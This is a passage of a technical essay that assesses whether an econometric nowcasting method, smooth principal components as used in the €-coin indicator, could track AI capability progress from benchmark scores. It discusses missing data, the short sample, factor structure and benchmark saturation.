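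The target is a statistical construction, so a comparison with published GDP is also useful. For growth in the current quarter, New Eurocoin's typical error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.29 for a standard forecast based on past GDP alone. For year-on-year growth one quarter ahead, expressed as a quarterly rate, the errors were 0.13 and 0.17. Only the first difference is statistically significant.

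### The US test

Giovannelli and colleagues ran a much longer test, using 122 monthly series from FRED-MD, a general-purpose database of US economic statistics. They computed a nowcast for January 1980 from the preceding twenty years of data, then moved the twenty-year window forward one month at a time until December 2018, which gave 468 nowcasts. At each step they re-estimated how many common shocks and common movements the panel contained, so these choices did not benefit from hindsight.

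Giovannelli and colleagues smoothed quarterly and year-on-year GDP growth with Baxter and King's filter and used the results as targets. The filter uses three years of data on either side of each month, so each target is the value an analyst could have calculated three years later. For the last two years of the test, some of those later months fall after the sample ends in December 2019, so the target relies partly on extrapolation.

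| Method | Quarterly: error | Quarterly: revision | Annual: error | Annual: revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth components | 0.333 | 0.185 | 0.291 | 0.108 |
| Ordinary components | 0.378 | 0.354 | 0.315 | 0.201 |
| Filter with forecasts | 0.406 | 0.203 | 0.301 | 0.063 |
| Filter padded with the mean | 0.479 | 0.168 | 0.509 | 0.103 |

Each figure is again the mean squared error divided by the target's variance, this time with the variance taken over the test period. Guessing the target's average every month would give an error of 1. The best method's error of 0.333 means that its nowcast was typically off by 58% of the target's standard deviation, which leaves a good deal of uncertainty about current growth.

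Smooth components were the most accurate for quarterly growth. A standard test rejects equal accuracy with ordinary components at the 10% level, which is weak evidence given 39 years of data. One reason is that nowcast errors persist from one month to the next, so the 468 nowcasts amount to far fewer independent comparisons. The test period contains only five US recessions.

For annual growth, the method's advantage nearly disappears. The filter with forecasts, which uses only GDP, had an error of 0.301, against 0.291 for the method, and its revisions were just over half as large. Year-on-year growth depends mostly on quarters that are already over, so a simple forecast of the remainder does well and the other 122 series add little.

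The filter padded with the mean also had slightly smaller revisions than smooth components at both horizons. This is weak evidence in the filter's favor, because an estimate that always stays near the average needs little revision, and the filter's annual estimates missed half of the target's variance. Comparing smooth components with ordinary components is more informative because both methods use the same panel. The revisions for smooth components were roughly half as large.

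The errors and revisions are much larger than in the euro-area test, partly because the two tests used different measures and partly because the US economy of the early 1980s was harder to track than the euro area around 2000. Re-estimating the number of common movements every month may also have made the weights jump. But nobody had selected the FRED-MD series for their correlation with GDP growth over the test period, so the US figures probably better indicate how the method would perform on a new panel.

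Giovannelli and colleagues also checked whether the method estimates its uncertainty accurately. They drew many simulated versions of the panel's spectral density, recomputed the weights and the nowcast for each, and used the spread of the results as a probability distribution. If these distributions are accurate, the target should fall in each tenth of the distribution in 10% of months. The quarterly nowcasts pass this check, but the annual ones fall slightly outside the 95% limits because they overpredicted growth around 2009, early in the Great Recession. Giovannelli and colleagues call this common in real-time macroeconomic forecasting.

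### Why economists could run these tests

The US test needed about 60 years of data: 20 to estimate the first set of weights, 39 to score the nowcasts, and later data to calculate the target. Each series also had to measure roughly the same thing throughout. An index of industrial production covers much the same activity in 2018 as in 1960, and when statistical offices change a definition, they usually recalculate older figures to match.

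Even in economics, researchers have to build some series from more than one source. Official euro-area GDP in the New Eurocoin panel begins only in 1991. For earlier years, Altissimo and colleagues used figures that other economists had reconstructed, and rescaled them to avoid a jump where the two series meet.

GDP nowcasts can also be checked later. Within a year or so, there is enough new data to calculate the slow component quite accurately without the panel, so researchers can identify bad nowcasts and rank methods that disagreed. AI capability has no comparable figure that becomes available later.

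### The pandemic

Giovannelli and colleagues excluded all data after March 2020 because the pandemic was a major structural break, and they left estimating smooth components through it to later research. The Bank of Italy could not exclude those data because it publishes New Eurocoin every month, under the name €-coin, with the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists.

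The bank kept publishing €-coin throughout and never revises past values, so the published figures are the ones readers saw at the time. According to Banca d'Italia's *In marzo €-coin è ulteriormente aumentato* (2021), the indicator's estimate of quarterly growth was 0.13% in March 2020, when much of Europe was already in lockdown, and −0.34% in April. It reached its lowest value, −1.59%, only in August, and was back at 0.11% in October.

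Euro-area GDP fell by about 3.5% in the first quarter of 2020 and 11.5% in the second, then grew by about 12% in the third. €-coin is meant to ignore fast movements, but even the ideal filter keeps part of this collapse and rebound. Applied to these GDP figures, with the months in between interpolated, the ideal filter gives slow growth of about −5% in the spring, close to zero in August and above 3% by November. Compared with this, €-coin reached its low several months late, at about a third of the right depth, and then missed most of the recovery.

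Aprigliano, Emiliozzi and Lippi (2022), in *Tracking economic growth in real time during the pandemic*, agree that €-coin failed to track the size of the collapse and the recovery, although it had done quite well in the global financial crisis and the sovereign debt crisis. They note that there were warning signs before those crises but none before the pandemic. The method relies on such signs because it uses leading series, such as orders and surveys, in place of missing future data, and in January 2020 those series gave no sign of the March lockdowns.

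The treatment of outliers may have made things worse. If the bank still replaced extreme values with averages in 2020, as in the original design, it would have deleted many of the figures that showed how deep the collapse was.

In January 2021 the bank switched to a revised version. According to VoxEU, CEPR's website, it used a new database and estimation sample, with more information on services. The original panel relied heavily on industry, but lockdowns hit services such as restaurants and travel especially hard.

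Banca d'Italia still publishes the indicator. Its *€-coin è sceso in novembre* (2026), released on 2 December, reports a fall from 0.51% in October to 0.36% in November. Its *€-coin è diminuito in settembre 2026* (2026) reports a larger fall in September, from 0.84% to 0.38%, and attributes it to higher market interest rates and weaker consumer confidence.

Banca d'Italia's *€-coin aumenta in dicembre, pur rimanendo su valori negativi* (2024) reports that €-coin rose 0.57 points in December 2023, mainly because government bond yields fell and share prices rose. Monthly moves of this size are surprising in an indicator of slow growth. A wave that takes at least a year to repeat can change in one month by at most about half the distance from its average to its peak. To rise 0.57 points in a month, it would have to swing more than a full point either side of its average, but €-coin stayed between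 −0.79% and 0.06% throughout 2023.

One reason is probably that the bank re-estimates the weights as data arrive but does not revise earlier values. The difference between two published values therefore combines a change in growth with a change in the weights. The 88% success rate in the euro-area test does not apply to such differences, because Altissimo and colleagues calculated both months' values with the same weights.

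## Turning benchmark scores into monthly series

Smooth principal components require one number per benchmark per month, but benchmark data come as a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and most cells are empty. Ho and colleagues used 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and had scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 cells, or 19%. The current table is larger, with 59 benchmarks and 264 models according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

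To turn such a table into a panel, we can assign each score to the month its model was released, then choose one number to represent each benchmark in each month. How we choose that number largely determines what the growth rates look like.

### Record, best of the month or interpolation

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) faced a similar choice, though for four capability measures and not for dozens of separate benchmarks. It prepared each measure in four ways:

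- *SOTA on release* (SOTA stands for "state of the art") keeps only models that beat every earlier model.
- *Named releases* keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaves out minor variants.
- *Daily max* carries the record forward, so that each day has the best score to date.
- *Daily interpolated* draws a straight line from each record to the next.

The first two give a list of dated points. That is enough to fit a curve, as Epoch AI wanted to do, but some months have no point. The other two give a monthly series if we take the value on the last day of each month. Another option, which Epoch AI did not use, is to take the best score among the models released each month.

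The table below shows each month's change in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in ECI points, under the three monthly options. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The table uses Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| Month in 2026 | Record to date | Best of the month | Interpolated record |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | −6.9 | 0.6 |
| February | 1.2 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
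| March | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| April | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| May | 0 | −4.0 | 0.5 |
| June | 0.8 | 4.8 | not yet known |
| July | 0 | −0.9 | not yet known |
| August | 0 | −4.5 | not yet known |

The best score among a month's new models depends mostly on which developers happened to release something. Kimi K2.5, the only January release in the data, scored 148.2, while December's best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had scored 155.1. The frontier had not fallen, because people could still use GPT-5.2 Pro. Swings like this reverse quickly, so an ideal low-pass filter would remove nearly all of them. (If the noise in the monthly level is unrelated from month to month, slow movements make up less than 1% of the variance of its changes.) But an ideal filter is not available at the end of the sample, and averaging across benchmarks does not cancel the swings, because they affect all benchmarks in the same month.

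The record to date has no such reversals, but for the ECI it was flat in 24 of the 41 months from April 2023 to August 2026. September and December 2024 account for 35% of the total rise. The record on a single benchmark is usually even more uneven.

Carrying the record forward also makes more frequent releases look like faster progress. Suppose the best capability that companies could release rises by one point a month. If they release a model every six months, the record is three months behind on average. If they switch to monthly releases, it is half a month behind on average. The record therefore gains an extra 2.5 points during the switch, so if the switch takes a year, progress appears 21% faster than it is.

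Epoch AI included interpolation to avoid this problem, and it works well for studying the past. For a nowcast, it has the same defect as the ideal filter because it requires the next record. The interpolated series in the table stops in June because nobody knew on 1 September when a new score would beat the 9 June record, or by how much.

Interpolation also moves gains to earlier dates. Of the 2.0 points it assigns to February, 1.9 belong to GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March. In a panel, a benchmark with rare records would therefore appear to lead the others. Worse, interpolation makes the monthly gains artificially smooth. If a record jumps every six months by unrelated amounts, and each jump is spread evenly over six months, 78% of the variance in monthly gains is slow, compared with 17% for unrelated monthly gains. The slow share μ, which is meant to measure how well the method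 works, would then mostly measure the effect of interpolation.

The record to date is therefore the best choice for a nowcast, despite its jumps. It is also biased upward, because lucky high scores stay in the record until they are beaten. If four equally capable models take a test, the best result will on average be about one standard error above their true level. With ten models, it will be about one and a half standard errors above. The bias therefore grows as companies release more models.

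Differences in testing conditions can distort scores more than chance does. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and averaged 55%, give or take three points. In a panel that mixed the two sources, a ten-point gap between two models could come entirely from how they were tested. It therefore seems safest to use one source per series and to average repeated runs. Epoch AI's index takes the highest score across settings, which makes sense for measuring a model's best performance but includes more lucky results, such as o4-mini's higher score on FrontierMath at medium effort.

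### Why scores are missing

Economic data have gaps too, but small ones. *Matrix Completion, Counterfactuals, and Factor Analysis of Missing Data* (Bai and Ng, 2019) reports that about 2% of the observations are missing from FRED-MD, the database behind the US test. Even so, keeping only the complete series might mean discarding 30 of its more than 130 series. Doing the same with a benchmark panel could easily leave no series at all.

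Some scores are missing because they are late. Epoch AI tests leading models from the main companies first, and others later or never. Under Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model enters the index only once it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Altissimo and colleagues dealt with late statistics by shifting each series by its publication delay. This works for statistics such as industrial production, which are always about equally late, but benchmark results have no fixed delay.

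Carrying a benchmark's record score forward hides this problem, because the record stays flat whether nobody has tested the new models or they have all failed to beat it. The panel should therefore have a missing value for any month unless somebody tested at least one model released that month that could plausibly have beaten the record, so that untested months don't count as zero progress.

Other benchmarks start in the middle of the sample. AI researchers have an advantage over economists here because they can run old models on new tests. For example, the data list GPT-4's score of 1% on OTIS Mock AIME under March 2023, although the test includes problems from 2025, so GPT-4 must have taken the full set later. This method works only while companies keep old models available, and it adds little when the test is so hard that all the old models score near zero.

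Finally, testers lose interest in saturated benchmarks. Epoch AI lists "unsaturated" in its *FAQ* as one of the properties it looks for, and it added OTIS Mock AIME to its own tests because MATH Level 5, an easier set of mathematics problems, was reaching saturation. As old tests drop out and new ones come in, few benchmarks overlap for long. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* could use only 17 benchmarks when it required every pair to have at least five models in common.

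The reasons for the gaps matter because most statistical methods make assumptions about them. *Factor-Based Imputation of Missing Values and Covariances in Panel Data* (Cahan, Bai and Ng, 2021) explains the two usual assumptions. Data are *missing completely at random* if the gaps are unrelated to both the observed and the missing values. They are *missing at random* if the observed data can explain any systematic difference between the missing and observed values.

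Benchmark scores fail the stricter condition, since saturated tests disappear because scores on them are high. They might still be missing at random if testers drop a benchmark only because of scores that everyone can see. But a developer that runs a test, gets a poor result and leaves it out of the announcement creates a gap that depends on the missing score itself. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and reduces it by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are flattering. A panel limited to those two sources would be less exposed to selective reporting, but it would lose 14 mostly older benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, whose scores rely on developers' reports.

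### Filling the gaps with a factor model

If a few common factors drive all the series, the series that we do observe in a month contain information about those we don't. The usual way of exploiting this is the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, which Stock and Watson adapted to principal components. *Constructing High Frequency Economic Indicators by Imputation* (2023) describes it as estimating the factors from a filled-in panel and then using them to predict the missing values. A simple version has four steps:

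1. Standardize each series using the months in which it is observed, and fill every gap with zero, which is now the series' average.
2. Compute the first r principal components of the filled panel and the loading of each series on them.
3. Replace each filled-in value with the one that the components and loadings predict for that series and month. Leave observed values alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the filled-in values stop changing.

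For example, suppose benchmark A gained 1, 2 and 3 points in three successive months, and benchmark B gained 2, 4 and 6. Benchmark C gained 1 and 2 points, and its third value is missing. To keep the arithmetic simple, we skip the standardization and start with C's average, 1.5, as the estimate of the missing value. With one component, the first round raises the estimate to 2.0, the second to 2.3 and the third to 2.5. The estimate converges on 3, as we would expect, since C matched A in the first two months.

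EM does not require any series to be complete and can handle large gaps, but its justification assumes that data are missing at random. *Estimation of large approximate dynamic matrix factor models* (2025) simulates panels with 25% or 50% of the values missing, either scattered or in blocks, and finds that a version of EM improves on a simpler estimator in both cases. But the simulated gaps were independent of the values, which made them easier to handle than the gaps in benchmark data. EM can also fill a saturated benchmark's later months with scores above 100%, unless one first converts the scores to logits, which have no upper limit.

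Bai and Ng's method makes no assumption about why values are missing. It estimates the factors from the series with no missing months, and the loadings from the months in which every series has a value. Principal components determine factors only up to a change of axes, so the method aligns the two estimates using the complete series, which appear in both. Multiplying the factors by the loadings then estimates every missing value. If 10 of 40 benchmarks were complete over 47 months, and all 40 had scores in 12 of those months, the method could in principle fill in the remaining 56% of the panel.

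But the method fails if there are no complete series or no complete months, and Bai and Ng advise against it when there are only a few of either. There may be no month in which GSM8K and FrontierMath were both informative, because GSM8K had been close to its ceiling for almost two years when o3-mini scored 11% on FrontierMath in January 2025. Cahan and colleagues avoid the need for complete months by regressing each incomplete series on the factors over whatever months it has. This suits benchmarks that start and stop at different times, but their method still requires a group of complete series.

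Cahan and colleagues warn that variances computed from imputed data are too low, because an imputed value contains only the common part of a series and no idiosyncratic noise. A benchmark with half its months filled in would appear to have only about half its true idiosyncratic variance. That would inflate its slow share, so smooth components would give too much weight to the benchmarks with the most missing data. To correct the bias, Cahan and colleagues add randomly drawn residuals to the imputed values, compute the covariances, and average them over many draws.

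One can also skip filling in the missing values when computing the weights, because smooth components need only covariances for that step. *Large Dimensional Latent Factor Modeling with Missing Observations* (2019) estimates the covariance of each pair of series from the months they share. Many pairs of benchmarks share too few months. Two benchmarks that overlap for a year have twelve pairs of values from the same month but only seven pairs five months apart, and two that never overlap have none. The current month's average also still requires a value for every benchmark that has a weight.

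### Forty-seven months

Even a panel without gaps would be too short. One can split a series of T months exactly into waves that complete one, two, three or more full cycles over the sample, with periods of T, T/2, T/3 and so on. The frequencies of these waves are called Fourier frequencies. January 2023 to November 2026 is 47 months, so the slowest waves have periods of 47, 23.5 and 15.7 months. The next has a period of 11.75 months, which is shorter than a one-year cut-off. That leaves three slow waves, compared with 20 in the 241-month window of the US test.

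Each wave has a size and a timing, so three waves give six independent numbers about the slow movement of a benchmark, and twenty waves give forty. A 95% confidence interval for the slow variance of a series runs from about 0.4 to 4.8 times the estimate with six numbers, and from 0.7 to 1.6 times with forty. With six numbers, two benchmarks with unrelated slow movements would show a correlation beyond ±0.75 about one time in twenty. The corresponding threshold in the US window is ±0.31. A set of 40 unrelated benchmarks has 780 pairs, about 39 of which would look strongly related by chance.

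The method estimates the spectral density from covariances at delays of up to M months, rather than directly from these waves, but the same shortage affects this estimate. Giovannelli and colleagues set M to 0.75 times the square root of the number of months, which gives 20 for their full sample of 61 years. The same rule would give about 12 for a 241-month window and 5 for 47 months.

With so few delays, the estimate cannot distinguish neighbouring frequencies, because the Bartlett window blurs the spectral density by about 2π/(M + 1) on either side of each one. For M = 5 that is π/3, twice the cut-off of π/6, so variance from waves as short as six months leaks into the estimate for the slowest ones. Applied to a pure two-year wave, the formula for Γφ counts 93% of the variance as slow with 20 delays and 68% with five. For an eight-month wave, the figures are 4% and 23%. Raising M to 11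 would reduce the blur to π/6, but the degrees of freedom, T/M, would fall from about nine to four.

More frequent data don't add slow waves, because their number depends on how many years the sample covers. Epoch AI's daily series would turn 47 months into 1,430 days, but with the same three waves slower than a year. Adding benchmarks averages out more idiosyncratic noise, but they all cover the same few years. In its April report, Epoch AI extended the ECI back to March 2022 by adding a score for GPT-3.5. Doing the same here would extend the sample to 57 months and four slow waves. To match the US window, a panel that starts in January 2023 would have to run until January 2043.

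A cut-off of six months instead of twelve would suit the data better, because the sample would then contain seven slow waves, and five delays are just about enough to resolve them. But the trend would then follow fluctuations of seven or eight months, which may reflect little more than companies' release schedules.

These figures also depend on each benchmark being informative for all 47 months. A benchmark that saturates after two years covers only one wave with a period longer than a year, and one that saturates after a year covers none.

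## How many common components benchmark scores have

Smooth principal components need at least two distinct common movements, so if all benchmarks moved together, they would fail even with decades of monthly data. Most studies of benchmark scores find one large component and at most a small second one. These studies compare models with each other, but the filter depends on how frontier scores move from month to month.

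### Comparisons across models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed the scores of 77 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) on eight benchmarks. The first principal component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three captured about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasized mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within each family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. When people take intelligence tests, the first component usually captures 40–60% of the variance, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), so language models seem to differ from each other in fewer ways than people do.

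Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeats the analysis on the newer and harder benchmarks behind the ECI. The first component captures about half of the variance, and its weights are all positive. The second has positive weights on tasks such as operating a computer, and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it and GPT-5 scores lowest. The second component is barely larger than those found in a same-sized table of random numbers, a comparison called parallel analysis.

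In several analyses from 2026, the first component has a larger share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both use scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests many models itself. Krakauer uses five well-known older benchmarks, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) uses 23 cybersecurity tasks.

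| Source | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96, counting reasoning settings separately | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% |

In all four cases, standard statistical rules support keeping only one component.

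How each study handled missing scores probably affects these shares. Ruan and colleagues filled in less than 1% of their data. Zhu started with 548 configurations and kept the 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks, and Krakauer kept 19 of 39 models. Epoch AI instead converted the scores to logits and filled each gap with a weighted average from the five nearest neighbours. Errors in the filled-in values may partly explain why its first component is smaller, though its benchmarks are also more varied.

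Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, analyzed a table of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the cells empty. They hid some of the known scores, predicted them using different numbers of components, and got the smallest errors with two. All 133 benchmarks load on the first component with the same sign. The second has coding and long documents at one end, and web search and competition mathematics at the other. For 42 models with complete scores on four benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variance and the second 7%.

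Two other prediction tests favour more than one dimension. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from the other eleven benchmarks. Three factors predicted better than one, but the squared error fell by only about 4% of the benchmarks' variance, and one factor did better with decision trees instead of linear regressions. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) gave 65 models the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, so no results were missing. A statistical model with several abilities predicted results on unseen tasks better than one with a single ability. The researchers still kept one general ability that affects every answer.

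A dimension can help predict scores without being shared across benchmarks, as a smooth component must be. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines the answers of more than 4,000 open models to individual questions from six benchmarks. Of the six structures they compared, the researchers favor one with a general factor that affects all questions and a separate factor for each benchmark. In a panel with one series per benchmark, those separate factors would be idiosyncratic, leaving a single common component. However, many of the models are variants of a few base models, so the sample is effectively smaller than 4,000.

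These studies strongly support one dominant component across models. The second is probably real, but it is small, and what it measures depends on which benchmarks are included.

### From differences between models to movements over time

A table of scores combines differences between models released in the same month with improvement from earlier models to later ones. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations between benchmarks, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

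Krakauer found that release date alone explains 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each of the five benchmarks. After he removed a linear time trend from each benchmark, the first component's share of variance fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, a similar adjustment lowered the first factor's share of common variance from about 75% to 60%. A general component therefore remains among models of the same age. Much of it may come from model size, since Hardy and colleagues found that their general factor rises strongly and consistently with parameter count. Leaderboards include many small models, but these rarely set records, so variation in size is mostly absent from the frontier.

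Benchmark scores can have a different number of components across models than over time. Suppose large models beat small ones at both mathematics and coding, but developers find a better training method for mathematics in spring and one for coding in autumn. Scores across models would have mostly one component, while monthly gains at the frontier would have two. Conversely, if companies have lasting specialities but all improve at the same pace, scores across models have several components and gains at the frontier have one.

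Frontier scores over time could show how many common components benchmarks have only if one analysed gains instead of levels. Suppose 40 benchmarks each gain one point a month on average, with a standard deviation of one point, and their gains are unrelated. After 47 months, the first component of the levels would explain about 98% of the variance because all the scores have risen. The first component of the monthly gains would explain about 9%, which is what chance produces in a panel of this size.

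Krakauer also checked whether the structure changed over time. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that reasoning models opened up a second dimension. They may have, but the evidence is very weak, because the first component would typically capture about 60% of the variance among four models even if their scores on the benchmarks were unrelated. When he instead added models one at a time to a growing sample, the first component never captured less than 90%.

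None of these studies analysed monthly gains at the frontier, so the number of components in those gains is unknown. But major releases alone make a strong common component likely, because one release can set records on many benchmarks at once. Google reported record results on nineteen benchmarks when it released Gemini 3. In a month without a major release, most records don't change.

### Why one factor leaves nothing to filter

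If a single factor drives all the benchmarks, we can write its monthly gain as f(t) = s(t) + h(t), where s is slow, h is fast, and the two are uncorrelated. The slow common part of benchmark i is λ(i)s(t) and the fast common part is λ(i)h(t). Both have the same loading, so a benchmark that responds twice as strongly as another to slow progress also responds twice as strongly to a sudden jump.

Let λ be the list of all the loadings and Γe the covariance matrix of the idiosyncratic components. The slow share of an average with weights z is

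(z'λ)² var(s) / [(z'λ)² var(f) + z'Γe z],

and dividing the top and bottom by (z'λ)² gives

var(s) / [var(f) + z'Γe z / (z'λ)²].

The weights now appear only in the last term, which measures idiosyncratic noise relative to the factor. The weights that maximize the slow share are therefore the ones that measure f(t), including its jumps, most accurately. Adding benchmarks cannot raise the share above the factor's own, var(s)/var(f). No second smooth component exists, because any average uncorrelated with the one that maximizes the slow share has a slow share of zero.

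For example, suppose a major release raises the factor by six points every six months, and nothing happens in between. The trend is one point a month. The ideal filter with a twelve-month cut-off would recover it exactly, because a pattern that repeats every six months contains no slower waves. Now take 40 benchmarks, each with a loading of one and independent noise with a standard deviation of three points. Their average has only about half a point of noise, so it shows roughly six points in release months and zero in the others. With 4,000 benchmarks, the noise would almost disappear, but the estimate would still jump between six and zero.

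Regressing the target on the smooth component, as economists do with GDP, would shrink these jumps but would not recover the trend. If the factor's monthly gains are unrelated to one another, its value in the current month explains only one sixth of the variance of its slow part, leaving an error of 83%. Filtering the factor over time reduces the error to 42%, as for any series with unrelated monthly gains. With one factor, it is therefore better to combine the benchmarks into an index and filter that, though this brings back the problem of missing future months.

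### What would help

A second component would be enough only if at least one combination of the components moves slowly. If the second component also moves in jumps, every combination of the two will jump. The difference between Claude models and others is a plausible example of such a component, since it would show up at the frontier mainly when Anthropic or a competitor releases a model.

Altissimo and colleagues could rely on shocks that reached different series in the euro-area panel at different times. Benchmarks would similarly need to fall into groups that respond to the same advance after reliably different delays. The table below assumes that advances are unpredictable from month to month and that each group is large enough for its noise to average out.

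| Groups of benchmarks | Highest possible slow share |
|---|---|
| One group | 17% |
| Two groups, one month apart | 33% |
| Two groups, six months apart | 17% |
| Four groups at successive monthly delays | 60% |
| Six groups at successive monthly delays | 79% |

Two groups six months apart are no better than one, because averaging them only splits each jump into two smaller ones. Spreading a jump out requires several closely spaced groups.

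Such delays are hard to explain if the panel dates every score by the model's release month, because a release then affects all benchmarks in that month, even if testers publish some results later. Delays can only arise when different models raise different benchmarks, as when one model raises scores on easy problems and a later model raises them on hard ones.

The lag between an easy benchmark's rise and a hard one's depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the easy benchmark rises fastest when the frontier is at 130 on the ECI, and the hard one when it is at 142. The lag is twelve months if the frontier gains one point a month, but six if it gains two. Weights estimated during the slower period would be wrong during an acceleration, when people would most want a reliable nowcast. Differences in difficulty can also produce components that look like separate factors but only reflect floors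 and ceilings in the scores.

Even if the delays are constant, a group of benchmarks that responds three months late mostly repeats what the other benchmarks showed three months earlier. The panel would still need series that move before the frontier does.

Such series may have to come from outside benchmarks. Investment in computing capacity is one candidate, since developers need computers before they can train a model. Ruan and colleagues also found that training compute is closely related to general capability within model families. However, Zhu found that training compute added little once he had accounted for release date, so the relation may be too loose across companies to give a useful early signal.

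Researchers could test for useful delays by choosing a few groups of series in advance and correlating their monthly gains at different lags. With 47 months of data, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.3 to be distinguishable from chance. A search through many groupings and delays would find some that large by luck, so a convincing result would also have to hold in months that the researchers had not used to choose the groups.

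## How saturation distorts the extracted trend

The factor model gives every series a fixed loading, so a benchmark that gains two points when capability rises by one unit this year should gain two points for the same rise next year. But no AI model can score above 100%. As scores approach that limit, the same improvement in capability adds fewer and fewer points, so the loading shrinks towards zero. This decline usually takes a year or more, so a filter that removes only faster movements leaves its effect in the trend.

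### How a score responds to capability

The formula behind the ECI, which Ho and colleagues introduced, describes scores with an S-shaped curve:

p = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the score as a fraction of the maximum, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The more similar the tasks are in difficulty, the larger the slope α is, because models go from solving few of them to solving most of them within a narrower range of capability.

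Differentiating the formula gives the gain in score per unit of capability:

dp/dC = αp(1 − p).

| Score | Response to capability | Compared with a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25α | 100% |
| 80% | 0.16α | 64% |
| 95% | 0.048α | 19% |
| 99% | 0.010α | 4% |

The response at 5% is the same as at 95%, so a benchmark that is much too hard also barely registers progress.

The slope also determines how long a benchmark remains useful. The score rises from 5% to 95% as capability rises by 5.9/α units. If α is 2 and the frontier gains one unit a year, this takes 2.9 years, near the upper end of the one to three years that Epoch AI gives for saturation. Doubling the slope makes a benchmark more precise in the middle of its range but halves the time it remains useful.

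### Steady progress that looks like a halt

Suppose three benchmarks each have a slope of 2 and have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2, and frontier capability rises by one unit a year.

| Capability | Easy | Medium | Hard | Mean score | Gain over the year, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 2% | under 1% | 5% | |
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 2% | 21% | 17 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% | 29 |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 79% | 29 |
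| 3 | over 99% | 98% | 88% | 95% | 17 |
| 4 | over 99% | over 99% | 98% | 99% | 4 |

(The gains come from unrounded scores.) Capability rose at the same rate throughout, but someone who saw only the mean score would conclude that progress sped up, held its pace for a year and then nearly stopped.

A real acceleration in the last year would barely show in the mean score. If capability rose by two units that year instead of one, the mean would gain 4.6 points instead of 4.0. Either gain would look like a sharp slowdown after the previous year's 17 points. This is a serious defect because people want a nowcast mainly as an early warning of faster progress.

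Smoothing does not help, because smooth principal components are designed to extract slow movements that the benchmarks have in common. The rise and fall in the gains takes five years and affects all three benchmarks, so it fits that description. A high slow share would therefore not be evidence that the method had found the trend in capability.

The distortion would disappear if the panel had benchmarks at every level of difficulty, including many far above the frontier. Scores on harder benchmarks would start to rise as scores on easier ones flattened, and the mean score would rise by the same amount each year. With a limited panel, the extracted trend depends partly on how quickly researchers produce harder tests.

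### Saturated series still count

Altissimo and colleagues standardize each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed over the whole sample. This distorts the data from saturated benchmarks. Once a benchmark saturates, its monthly gain is zero, but its average gain is positive, so the standardized series shows below-average progress in every later month.

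Suppose a benchmark gained the same amount every month for a fraction a of the sample and nothing afterwards. Its standardized monthly gain after saturation is −√(a/(1 − a)), which is −1 if it rose for two years and has been flat for two. If half the benchmarks in an equally weighted panel have saturated this way and the other half are gaining at their usual pace, the panel average is −0.5, which would indicate a slowdown that has not happened. The error shrinks slowly as the flat period gets longer. After six flat years, the saturated benchmark's value would still be −0.58.

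Standardizing over recent months instead amplifies the noise in saturated benchmarks. Their recent variation is almost all noise, and dividing by its small standard deviation gives that noise the same variance as real progress on other benchmarks.

### False leading indicators

In the example, the medium benchmark repeats the easy one's scores a year later, and the hard benchmark repeats them two years later. Real mathematics benchmarks have followed a similar pattern. In Epoch AI's data, scores on GSM8K were near the ceiling before scores on OTIS Mock AIME began to rise, and GPT-5, which nearly reached the ceiling on OTIS Mock AIME, scored only 27% on FrontierMath.

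Smooth principal components rely on leading series to stand in for missing future data. An analyst who estimated leads and lags from the example's past gains would find that the easy benchmark leads the medium one by a year. But its gains come first only because its difficulty is lower. They don't provide advance information about capability the way new orders do about production.

The mistake would be most harmful once the easy benchmark saturates. In the past, a slowdown on the easy benchmark always preceded one on the harder benchmarks, so the estimated relations would imply that the harder benchmarks will slow next. Their scores will flatten, but only because they are also approaching 100%.

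### False components

The previous section found that smooth principal components need at least two common components. Saturation can make one capability look like two.

Psychologists have long known about this problem. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, argue that AI benchmarks are tests in the same sense as the ones psychologists give people, and that the same statistical models apply to both.

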